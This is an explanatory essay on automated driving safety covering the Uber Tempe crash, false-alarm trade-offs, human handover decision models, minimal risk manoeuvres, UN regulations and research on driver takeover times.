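The detector in the last row would be the most pleasant to drive with, but it misses thirty times as many dangers as the one in the first row. A detector whose alarms are false nine times out of ten can still be worthwhile if the false alarms are infrequent enough. People put up with smoke alarms that mostly react to cooking because a missed fire is much worse than a minute of noise. If a scene lasts one second, the detector in the first row would alert the driver needlessly about every 17 minutes, and few people would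 pay for that. If a false alarm makes the car brake hard instead of sounding a chime, the car behind may run into it.

Ford made this choice with the 65 mph rule that played a part in the San Antonio crash. Under the rule, a vehicle counted as stationary if the sensors had never detected it moving. The distinction makes engineering sense, because an object that has moved cannot be a fixed structure such as a bridge. Ford told the NTSB that, besides the false alarms themselves, it was worried about the effect of sudden, needless braking on surrounding traffic.

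In effect, Ford replaced an uncertain inference with a speed threshold the car could check. Above 65 mph, the cruise control would never brake for a stopped car it had not seen moving, which also kept it from braking for a bridge it had mistaken for one. Below that speed, it could brake for such a car, but only if the sensors established that the object was a hazard.

Ford's automatic emergency braking needed high confidence from camera and radar together, whereas radar alone could trigger a collision warning for a moving object. The stricter requirement for braking is reasonable because a mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken emergency stop. But the extra evidence may come too late, as in a fatal BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia in 2024, when the system detected a stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact and its confidence was still too low to trigger braking.

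Better sensing can reduce both kinds of error at once. A US rule requires most new light vehicles from September 2029 to brake automatically to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. Automatic braking must at least activate at speeds up to 90 mph. Ford based its threshold on what it thought the sensors in a car built for 2022 could do.

### The Tempe crash

The best-documented case of a car failing to recognise a situation it could not handle is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, described in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber was testing a modified Volvo XC90 that could drive itself around a mapped 11.2-mile loop, with an employee in the driving seat to watch the road and step in if needed. At 9:58 p.m. the car was approaching a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle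 across the road, well away from any crosswalk.

Uber's system detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. It never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
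| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
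| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Delay ended; alert sounded and plan to slow gradually began |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | – | Operator took the steering wheel |

The changing labels mattered so much because the software predicted an object's movement from its previous positions and a typical goal for that type of object, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the previous positions. The software assigned no goal to an "unknown object", so it treated anything with that label as stationary. The woman walked steadily across the road for more than four seconds, but the software kept discarding the measurements that would have shown this.

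Jaywalking is a familiar hazard. Uber's training course made operators practise with dummies that stood in for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones while testing. But the software's design did not allow for jaywalking. This is a clear example of the semantic gap, because the specification left out a situation that people throughout the company knew about.

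The one-second delay was a trade-off between misses and false alarms. Uber was concerned that the system would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. When an emergency seemed to call for hard braking, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator that the delay had begun.

Even after the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had capped braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to avoid her within those limits, so the car did not brake hard to reduce the speed of the impact.

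Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have helped, but Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two sets of radar interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. With the emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

That left the operator to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. In a police test at the same hour of night, an officer driving the car could see a colleague standing in for the pedestrian from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB concluded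 that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. Its safety case relied on the operator to catch whatever the software missed, but the operator received the first alert only a fifth of a second before the collision.

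The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, but its changing labels for an object near its path were good evidence of trouble. The software labelled it a vehicle, then unknown, then a vehicle again, then a bicycle, which shows that the software had failed to identify the object. A rule to slow down for anything whose label keeps changing would be crude and would produce false alarms, but it would have used that evidence.

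After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed, and to treat crossing the road as a possible goal for any pedestrian. It also removed the one-second delay. When Uber re-ran the crash in simulation, a later version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. Uber said the changes to braking had brought no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45, and a slower car has more time to gather evidence before it must brake.

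### What newer driving models change

Uber's software detected an object, labelled it, predicted its path and then planned a response, with each stage using the results of the one before. Some newer systems replace these stages with a single AI model that turns sensor data into driving decisions, an approach known as end-to-end driving. According to a Japanese paper of October 2026 for a United Nations working group, summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026), these systems respond more flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps. An end-to-end model does not have to classify an object as a bicycle or something else before slowing down, so it could avoid the particular mistake that Uber's software made.

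According to the same paper, it is hard to see why an end-to-end model made a decision, to reproduce the decision, or to find the root cause of a crash. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash in steps of a tenth of a second because the software had logged each label and prediction. A model without intermediate labels is also harder to monitor, because there are fewer places to look for signs that it cannot handle a situation.

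Vision-language models, which learn from text as well as images, are more directly relevant to recognising strange objects. Their training data includes armchairs and handwritten "road closed" signs, even if no driving engineer thought of them. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, which the company described in 2025, produces a written chain of reasoning along with a planned path. Nvidia reported up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than with a comparable model that produced only the path. But a model that can recognise a hazard may still fail to report it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* concerns models that leave out safety-critical signals when given another task, even though they could otherwise report them.

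Robotaxis offer a harder test because they encounter unusual situations with nobody in the driving seat. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo later said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. Unlike Uber's cars, they could detect when they were uncertain, and on an ordinary day staff could handle the requests. But with signals out at hundreds of junctions at once, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, leaving some cars stuck in the road.

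That same autumn, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped school bus, some of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo issued a software recall in December. Few traffic laws are clearer than those on school buses, so these failures had little to do with ambiguity.

The claim that computers cope badly with ill-defined situations is therefore too broad for driving systems in 2026. Burton and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was impossible to specify the urban environment completely. That is still true, but robotaxis now drive in it every day by learning from examples instead of relying on a complete specification, much as one would expect from Simon's argument. The car is weaker at estimating its own reliability, and that estimate can fail as easily in a well-defined situation as in an ill-defined one.

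### When a police officer gives the instructions

Regulators have had to decide how far a car may rely on a person to recognise a situation it cannot handle. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Guidance on interpreting the rules was still in draft that spring, and one disputed point was how a car should respond to instructions from a police officer or other road-safety official.

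A British proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would require the system to have ways to detect and respond to instructions such as pulling over, giving way or avoiding a particular road. These might come by siren, light, loudspeaker or written sign. If the system has a fallback user, the person who must be ready to take over, it may respond by handing over control. A competing proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would make the driving system always responsible for both detecting the instructions and responding to them. A later draft listed on GlobalAutoRegs uses softer wording, under which a transfer to the fallback user "could be" an appropriate response.

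There is a good case for the British approach, because a driver who looks up and sees an officer pointing at a side street will usually understand at once, and if not, the officer can talk to the driver. The car doesn't have to work out what to do, but it must still detect that the person in the road is an officer and that the signal is meant for it, or the driver will never get the request to take over.

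## Choosing between driving on, handing over and stopping

When a car's software detects signs of trouble ahead, the car can keep driving, ask its driver to take over, or stop. Any of these may end in a crash. Engineers first worked out the mathematics of a simpler version of this choice for machines that read printed characters.

### When to pass a case to a person

A character-reading machine can guess at a smudged letter, or reject it and leave it to a clerk. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), the engineer C. K. Chow analysed the best rule for rejecting, now known as the reject option. The rule requires a penalty for a wrong answer and a penalty for a rejection. If the machine's best guess has probability *p* of being right, the average penalty for guessing is (1 − *p*) times the penalty for an error. The machine should reject the letter whenever that exceeds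 the penalty for a rejection. With penalties of 10 for an error and 1 for a rejection, it should reject any letter for which its best guess is less than 90% likely to be right.

If a crash is assigned a loss of 1,000 and a handover a loss of 3, the car would drive on only while the risk of a crash stayed below 0.3%. This rule assumes that the software estimates the risk accurately, but a classifier that labels an armchair a car with 99.2% confidence will rarely reject an input.

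Chow's rule also gives every refusal the same penalty, as if the clerk read all letters equally well. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag drop that assumption in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), where a classifier can pass any case to a human expert who also makes mistakes. If all mistakes are equally bad and asking the expert carries no penalty, the best rule is to pass on a case when the expert is more likely than the classifier to get it right. A classifier that is 85% sure about a scan should pass it to a radiologist who reads 95% of such scans correctly, but keep it if the radiologist reads only 80% correctly.

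Mozannar and Sontag's method trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, on examples that record both the true answer and the expert's answer. The classifier can then concentrate on cases where the expert is weak. This partly addresses Bainbridge's complaint about leftover tasks, because the person gets the cases that people handle better, including some that the machine could have attempted.

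A driver has to respond before the car reaches the hazard, whereas a radiologist can return to a scan later and find it unchanged. The same driver may also be alert on one occasion and asleep on the next. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) cites research showing that drivers who have not scanned across a curve some five to eight seconds before reaching it fail to slow down enough. A handover in dense traffic, or where a pedestrian might suddenly step out, can itself be dangerous. In principle, a deferral rule could take the driver's condition and the time available as inputs, but its training examples would have to include sleepy people taking over in real traffic, which nobody can ethically collect in quantity.

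### An example with invented costs

Suppose again that a crash costs 1,000, in whatever units also measure annoyance and delay. The risks below are invented too.

| Option | Risk of a crash | Expected crash cost | Other cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1% | 10 | None | 10 |
| Hand over to an alert driver | 0.2% | 2 | 1 for the nuisance | 3 |
| Hand over to a sleeping driver | 5% | 50 | 1 for the nuisance | 51 |
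| Stop | 0.5% | 5 | 3 for the delay | 8 |

The car should hand over to an alert driver but stop if the driver is asleep, even when the road and the software's chance of error are the same.

In practice the car can only estimate the driver's condition. If the probability that the driver is asleep is *q*, the expected loss from handing over is 3(1 − *q*) + 51*q*, or 3 + 48*q*. This is less than the loss of 8 from stopping only while *q* is below 5/48, or about 10%. On these figures the car should stop even when the driver is 85% likely to be awake, because an unnecessary stop loses only 5 units more than handing over, while handing over to a sleeping driver loses 43 more than stopping.

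The answer also depends on where the car would stop. On a fast, unlit motorway, stopping might carry a 2% risk of a crash, which brings its expected loss to 23. If the driver were asleep, the car would then do better to drive on, with an expected loss of 10, at least as far as the next safe place. If a wide shoulder were within reach and stopping there carried a risk of only 0.1%, the expected loss from stopping would fall to 4. The car should then stop unless it was about 98% certain that the driver was awake.

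### Planning for a driver who responds late

Zilberstein, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asks what a machine can guarantee when the person it depends on is slow to respond. He calls a system semi-autonomous if it can work alone under some conditions but may need human help to reach its goal. Some of these systems don't include people's actions in their plans. NASA's Curiosity rover, for instance, goes into a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities and waits for engineers on Earth to send a new plan. Others do include people's actions, and account for the chance that a person will respond late or make a mistake.

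In Zilberstein's terms, a system is in a "live state" while it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and at a "dead end" once it cannot, like a rover with a flat battery and no means of charging it. A "strong" semi-autonomous system plans for human help and always stays in a safe state, even if the help comes late. Any other system that plans for human help is "weak". The guarantee depends on a stated model of human behaviour, in which people may delay or err but eventually act.

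A car whose safety depends on the driver looking up within the next few seconds, like the Ford in San Antonio, cannot guarantee safety while it waits for a slow driver. A Level 3 car that stops when nobody takes over comes closer. But a driver who has had a heart attack will never act, and while a rover can wait safely for days, a car at motorway speed must find somewhere to stop before it can wait. Planning for a slow driver also does not address silent failures.

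Zilberstein suggests that a strong system could override human actions that lead to dead ends and take "idle actions" that give the person more time to respond. The nearest equivalent for a car is slowing down. A car travelling at 100 km/h reaches a hazard 278 metres away in ten seconds, while at 60 km/h it takes almost 17 seconds.

He also proposes that the planner should put staying in a live state first and the cost of reaching the goal second. This can lead to a different choice from adding up costs. With the wide shoulder, stopping costs 4 and handing over to an alert driver costs 3, so the handover has the lower total even though it carries twice the risk of a crash. A planner that put safety first would stop instead. But unless it tolerated some risk, it would never let the car set out, since every journey carries some.

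The choice can begin before the car sets off. Robohub's *Programming safety into self-driving cars* (2015) describes a route planner that Zilberstein built with Kyle Wray and Abdel-Illah Mouaddib. If the driver was tired, the planner favoured roads on which the car could drive itself.

*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Luis Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) presents a model in which one part plans the route and another manages each handover. The second part uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to plan a series of actions when the planner cannot see the true state. The hidden state includes the driver's condition. The planner keeps a probability for each possible state, revises the probabilities after every observation, and chooses its next action by considering what may follow, including the information it might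 gain.

The costs in the table show why looking ahead helps. If the cabin camera indicates a 20% chance that the driver is asleep, handing over would cost 12.6 on average and stopping would cost 8, so the car should stop. But it could first ask the driver to touch the steering wheel. Assume that 90% of alert drivers would do so in time and 5% of sleeping drivers would brush the wheel by accident.

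If the driver touches the wheel, the chance that they are asleep falls to 1.4%, and handing over has an expected loss of about 3.7. If they don't, the chance rises to 70% and the car should stop. The driver will touch the wheel 73% of the time, so asking first has an expected loss of 4.8, which is 3.2 less than stopping at once. A crash counts as a loss of 1,000, so this advantage disappears if the extra seconds spent asking raise the crash risk by just over 0.3%. A hazard close ahead could easily add that much.

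Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein proved that their combined model meets their conditions for ensuring that whoever has control can act, and tested it on road data from ten cities. The proof applies only to drivers who behave as the model assumes, so if real drivers wake more slowly, the planner may choose a handover when it should stop the car.

### Where the car comes to rest

The table includes a crash risk for stopping because a minimal risk manoeuvre may leave the car somewhere dangerous. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) quotes the SAE definition of the time, under which the manoeuvre's purpose is "to reduce the risk of a crash" when a trip cannot or should not continue. Despite the word "minimal", a car can meet that definition by stopping in its lane if driving on would have been riskier.

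The danger of an in-lane stop comes mainly from the traffic behind. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 45 metres to stop from 60 km/h, but about 147 metres from 130 km/h. Some following drivers will be looking elsewhere or relying on automation. If a Level 3 car stops in a fast lane, the cruise control of a Level 2 car behind it may be designed not to brake for it, as in the San Antonio crash.

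The table sets the top speeds of the Honda, Mercedes and BMW systems beside their types of stop, which follow Hua and colleagues.

| System | Top speed in Level 3 | If the driver does not take over |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | 50 km/h | Slows and stops, changing lanes to reach the shoulder where there is one |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | 64 km/h in the US, later 95 km/h in Germany | Stops in its current lane |
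| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 60 km/h | Stops in its current lane |

Honda's car also sounds its horn and flashes its hazard lights as it slows. Changing lanes can leave its original lane clear, but the car has to cross in front of other traffic and needs working sensors to the side and rear. If the car is stopping because a sensor has failed, changing lanes may be riskier than braking in lane, which is a much simpler manoeuvre.

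Stopping in lane is reasonable in a traffic jam but harder to justify at higher speeds. Mercedes limited the 95 km/h version of Drive Pilot to the right-hand lane, behind another vehicle, which at least kept the car out of the overtaking lanes. BMW's system also worked in the dark, when a stopped car is harder to see. Hua and colleagues note that little is known about the safety of Level 3 cars in real traffic, so comparing stopping with driving on or handing over relies on engineering judgement.

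### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 157, which already covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires the system to "manage all situations including failures", in the text reproduced by Lexploria. If the driver has not responded ten seconds after a takeover request, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. A severe failure can justify starting the manoeuvre sooner. The car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², and at that rate it stops from 60 km/h in about 35 metres.

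The rules that the UN forum approved in June 2026 cover automated driving much more broadly. One version, Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object in a notice dated 30 July, and the regulation will take effect when that period ends unless more than a fifth of them object.

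Regulation 185 separates features that need a fallback user from those that do not. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the duties for features that need one. The system must check that the user is ready before transferring control. If no user is available or the user fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the regulation's name for the safer state at the end of the manoeuvre.

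Several governments evidently want the wording to be clearer. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed changes that are summarised on GlobalAutoRegs. One would add an explicit duty to fall back to a mitigated risk condition when there is too little time for a handover or the car cannot complete one. Another would have the car cancel a handover if the user is not "suitably engaged" when the time runs out. *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), part of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, also sets a deadline by defining the request as a demand to assume control by the end of a "transition period".

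The test of engagement matters because a person can grab the wheel while still half asleep. Under the same group's proposals, the user would have to be physically able to reach the controls and have responded appropriately. The car would give up control gradually as the user took over, and could take some of it back if the driving became unsafe. This is similar to Zilberstein's idea of overriding human actions that lead to dead ends.

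The rules leave the maker considerable freedom over where the car stops. According to draft guidance summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, they specify when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The car should finish fully stopped with its parking brake on. The guidance lists several possible results, including stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking space. An SAE proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would clarify that a car leaving its operational design domain must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it has a fallback user.

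China's mandatory standard is more specific. From July 2027, it requires new Level 3 vehicle types to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre if the fallback user does not take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Mercedes and BMW systems, which could only brake the car in its own lane, would not meet this requirement.

The UN rules may also produce little evidence about which stops are dangerous. In an April 2026 paper listed on GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out that the draft neither required makers to report a completed stop in an unsafe place nor defined an unsafe place. By July the working group had postponed until its next phase the question of stops whose location may have contributed to a collision. The regulator may never hear about a car that stops in a fast lane if the traffic behind narrowly avoids it.

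## Setting how much time the driver gets

A car must request a handover early enough for the driver to take control properly. A driver with too little time may grab the wheel and brake or swerve harder than necessary. To allow more time, the car has to detect trouble further ahead, and a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss an early request as a false alarm.

### From the request to the first input

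A driver who is typing a message when the takeover request comes has to notice the signal, look up, put the phone down and get hands and feet back to the controls. The driver also has to work out what is happening on the road and decide whether to brake, steer or carry on. Takeover time ends when the driver acts on that decision. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that researchers usually mark this moment as when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves past 10% of its travel.

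These steps overlap, and the physical ones seem to vary least. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which drivers took about the same time to get their hands and feet ready in each scenario, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Getting their hands on the wheel after a second or two is therefore weak evidence that drivers know what is going on.

The time budget also has to cover what the driver does after the first input. A driver who starts braking three seconds into a seven-second budget has four seconds left to slow down or change lanes. Liang and colleagues call this remainder the "takeover buffer".

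### How long drivers take

Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) ran one of the most influential experiments on takeover time. They put distracted drivers in a simulated car that was driving itself at 120 km/h and gave them either five or seven seconds to take over. Drivers given five seconds made their first input after 2.10 seconds on average, compared with 2.89 seconds for those given seven, but they drove worse. Even the drivers given seven seconds had a poor grasp of the traffic around them, yet seven seconds became a common choice in later experiments.

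Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) reviewed 25 takeover studies and found that drivers who were given more time took longer, on average, to take over. The most common time budgets were three, four, six and seven seconds, with average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively. In their own simulator experiment, 26 people travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency.

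The largest of these reviews, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each study tested one or more conditions, such as reading or not reading beforehand, which gave 520 average takeover times across all the studies. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Liang and colleagues still used these figures in 2026.

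Much of that range comes from differences in what drivers had to do. In one experiment, drivers took 0.87 seconds, but they only had to brake for a bright red stop sign. The longest average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to rush. Across all the studies, drivers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. The overall mean therefore depends partly on how urgent drivers thought the situation was, as well as on how fast they could respond.

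Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people may behave differently when a crash could hurt them. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, where the average time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer. But the drivers were in test programmes and were paid to watch the road, so these figures are a poor guide to how quickly an owner watching a film would respond.

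### Steady control takes longer

A driver can respond quickly and still steer unsteadily. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) used a simulator at the University of Leeds to measure how long this unsteadiness lasts. The automation switched off either at regular intervals, which drivers could learn to expect, or once a driver had looked away from the road for long enough. Drivers steered more steadily after the predictable switch-offs, but in both conditions they needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane.

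That is several times longer than any time budget in common use. A handover is therefore a bad moment to ask for a precise manoeuvre, such as steering between cones. But a car doesn't have to give 40 seconds' notice, because a driver may wander slightly within the lane for half a minute on an empty road without much danger.

Large, Burnett and colleagues, in *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, found that people new to Level 3 steered worse than that. Their 49 participants made the same half-hour simulated commute on five consecutive days, with the car driving itself for about 20 minutes along a dual carriageway. On four of the days, drivers got a warning 60 seconds before the handover and a takeover request ten seconds before it. On the first day, they drifted on average more than two metres to the left of the lane centre, and the average driver was still partly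 outside the lane ten seconds after taking over.

Drivers improved with practice. On the second and third days they needed about eight seconds to get back within the lane, and on the last two days they stayed in it. The fourth day was the surprise test, when bad weather forced a handover with only the ten-second request and an urgent alarm. Drivers drifted least on that day, perhaps because the alarm made them concentrate. But by then they had made three handovers in three days, and an owner might go weeks without one.

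### Phones, fatigue and sleep

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives a better idea of what causes a delay. The table shows the average change in mean takeover time.

| What changed | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of staying alert with no task | +1.19 s |
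| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| A visual task without anything in the hands | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| A second takeover, instead of the first | −1.00 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for traffic each come from five or fewer studies, and the evidence on traffic is inconsistent. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic, while a phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. But *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links heavier traffic to shorter takeover times. Heavy traffic gives a driver more to take in but can make the need to act more obvious.

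Experiments often put the same person through several takeovers in an hour, and people are about a second faster the second time, as the last row of the table shows. The average times may therefore be shorter than an owner would take in a real car at the first handover in months.

The difference between a phone and a fixed screen is easier to explain, since a driver has to put a phone down before steering with that hand. Participants in Large and colleagues' commuting study could bring whatever they liked, and more than 80% used their phones. Some also had laptops or wore reading glasses they had to take off. Participants spent almost 70% of the automated drive looking at what they had brought on the first day, and more than 80% on the last.

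A few participants slept, although the researchers had told all of them that they might have to resume driving. Hua and colleagues list sleeping among the kinds of misuse that studies of Level 3 automation have recorded.

The 1.19 seconds for closed eyes is a poor guide to how long a sleeping driver would need. A person who has just woken can remain groggy for many minutes, with slower reactions and worse judgement, even after taking hold of the wheel. If the driver is asleep, the car should therefore prepare to stop, not just add a few seconds to the time budget. Tiredness also impairs drivers who are awake. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites a study in which fatigued drivers with a five-second budget braked harder, chose worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing than alert drivers.

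### The slow drivers behind the average

In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020), who both worked on the review of 129 studies, warned against relying on its averages. They pointed out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than their group's mean, and that the people who crash are outliers.

Takeover times bunch at the fast end and have a long tail of slow responses. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. An illustrative lognormal with a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale has a mean of 2.8 seconds, close to the 2.72 that Zhang and colleagues found.

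Ten seconds is four times the median of 2.5 seconds, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing that by 0.5 puts ten seconds 2.77 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve. About 0.28% of the curve lies beyond that point, so the driver needs more than ten seconds in about 2,800 of every million requests.

The right-hand column of the table below raises the median to 3.8 seconds, which is roughly what a handheld phone might do.

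| Time budget | Late responses per million, median 2.5 s | Late responses per million, median 3.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 83,000 | 290,000 |
| 7 s | 20,000 | 111,000 |
| 10 s | 2,800 | 26,500 |
| 15 s | 170 | 3,000 |

When the median response time rises by 1.3 seconds, responses that take longer than the ten seconds allowed become more than nine times as common. A designer who looked only at the median might think ten seconds leaves an ample margin, because the typical driver needs less than four.

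A late response does not necessarily lead to a crash, because a Level 3 car should begin to stop if the driver does not respond. The figures also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail of the response-time distribution, where experiments provide little data. A study with 50 participants will usually include nobody as slow as the slowest person in a thousand.

### How far ahead the car must see

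In ten seconds a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, which may be farther than its sensors can reach. Makers of long-range automotive lidar typically quote ranges of about 200 to 300 metres, and the car needs more than a reflection from an object to recognise it.

If the car can reliably recognise a blocked lane at 250 metres, a driver travelling at constant speed gets 15 seconds before reaching it at 60 km/h but only 6.9 seconds at 130 km/h. The driver gets at least ten seconds only at speeds up to 90 km/h.

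The car can give the driver some extra time by slowing down while they prepare. If it brakes from 130 km/h at about 2.2 m/s², it would take ten seconds to cover the 250 metres and would slow to 50 km/h. That is moderate braking, but the traffic behind has to slow as well.

A map or a message from another vehicle can reveal some events from much further away. For example, a map shows where a motorway ends, so the car can prompt the driver to take over a kilometre in advance. Maps don't show new obstacles, such as a ladder that fell off a van a minute ago.

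### What the ten seconds in Regulation 157 cover

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the car to start a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond to a takeover request, which it calls a transition demand. The manoeuvre must start "earliest 10 s after the start of the transition demand". This rule is often summarised more broadly as giving the driver ten seconds to take over.

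The car must therefore normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop, and the clause allows a maker to set a longer wait. This does not guarantee that the request will come ten seconds before a hazard. According to Hua and colleagues, of the first three makers, only Mercedes-Benz explicitly stated a ten-second window, while Honda and BMW had not published a figure.

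How much warning the driver gets depends on the kind of event:

| Event | When the car must ask | What else the text requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Planned, such as a motorway exit | Early enough that the car could stop before the event if nobody took over | The car keeps driving while it waits |
| Unplanned, such as roadworks, bad weather or a fallen load | As soon as it detects the event | The car keeps driving and may slow down |
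| Severe failure of the system or vehicle | As soon as it detects the failure | The car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre at once |
| Imminent collision | No waiting period applies | The car must brake, as hard as necessary, or swerve |

At 130 km/h, a car approaching a planned event would travel 361 metres during the 10-second wait for the driver to respond, and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 m/s², the usual limit for the manoeuvre. It would have to issue the takeover request at least 524 metres before the event, unless it slowed earlier.

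The regulation sets no minimum notice for unplanned events. A general clause requires the request to leave enough time for a safe transition, but the car cannot request a handover for something it has not yet detected. The regulation compensates by requiring the car to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed at which the system may operate. Stopping from 130 km/h at 5 m/s² takes about 130 metres, while ten seconds' notice at that speed requires 361 metres. A car could therefore comply even if it first recognised an obstacle 150 metres away, about four seconds ahead, as long as it could stop in time.

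The regulation also uses 5 m/s² to define an emergency, treating a collision as imminent when braking more gently than that could not avoid it. The car must then act without waiting for the driver, and it may delay giving up control until the danger has passed. The system may also weaken or block driver input that creates the risk, such as a startled swerve towards another car.

In the most sudden cases, the regulation relies on the car's brakes. The ten seconds help with slower problems, such as fading lane markings or approaching bad weather, where the car can keep driving safely while the driver prepares to take over.

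The United Nations text also addresses some of the things that delay drivers. It requires the car to switch off films and other entertainment on its built-in screens as soon as it asks the driver to take over. The car can't switch off a phone in the driver's hand, which the experiments suggest is the bigger problem.

To check that the driver is available, the car must look for signs such as blinking or deliberate movement. If it has not confirmed at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. A driver who dozes off could therefore be asleep for up to 45 seconds before that request. If roadworks appeared during that time, the ten-second wait would begin while the driver was still asleep.

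A driver can end the wait by gripping the wheel while the car confirms they are looking at the road or the mirrors. That check cannot show whether the driver has understood the scene. The regulation lets the car reduce its steering support gradually after the handover, which may help with the unsteadiness that Merat and colleagues measured.

### Whether a driver can have too much time

Liang and colleagues propose in their 2026 review that takeover quality improves as the time budget grows until the driver has enough time, then slowly declines as the budget becomes needlessly long. They based this upside-down U curve on the literature and have not yet measured it.

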